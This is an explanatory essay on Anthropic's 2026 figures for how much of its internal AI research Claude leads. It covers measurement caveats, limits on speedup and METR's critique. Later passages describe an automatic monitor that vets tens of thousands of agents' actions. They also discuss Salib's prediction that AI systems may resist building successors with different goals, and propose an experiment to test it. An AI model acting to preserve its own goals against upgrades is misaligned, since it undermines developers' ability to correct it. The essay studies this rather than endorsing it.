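In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published figures on how much its Claude models contribute to its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated (did large parts of a task under close direction) in more than 90 per cent of the work. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work that Anthropic measured, which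 would have meant choosing the problem, solving it and putting the solution into use without human involvement.

The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced its figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The company grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. An AI system's ratings of AI work need independent checking. The sharp rise in the figures might also exaggerate the change, because work that moves from just below the threshold for "leads" to just above it counts as a complete switch.

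Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and the 26 per cent that Claude now does used to take 26 per cent of the time. Even if Claude finished that part instantly, research as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) unless the other tasks sped up too. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger.

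Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, objected that the earlier report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate development before fully automating it. METR also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys on the subject. A low score for full autonomy therefore doesn't prove that progress is slow.

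The larger difference from Omohundro's model is who makes the decisions. Anthropic decided how to divide its computing power for AI research, and about 6 per cent went to safety work in one week of July. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, but an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one action in 47,000. An agent that carries out a training task in these conditions is helping to improve AI systems, but it hasn't decided that a better successor would serve its own goal.

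The figures therefore can't confirm or refute Salib's prediction that AI systems will be reluctant to build successors whose goals might differ from theirs. To test the prediction, researchers would have to give a system a real choice between keeping its current design and accepting an upgrade, and vary the chance that the upgrade would change its goal.

For now, the expected-utility model may describe AI developers better than the systems they build. A company that earns more from a better system can buy more computers and use them to train the next one. It has a reason to keep doing this as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost, even if the system it is training has no goal that more computers would help it achieve.
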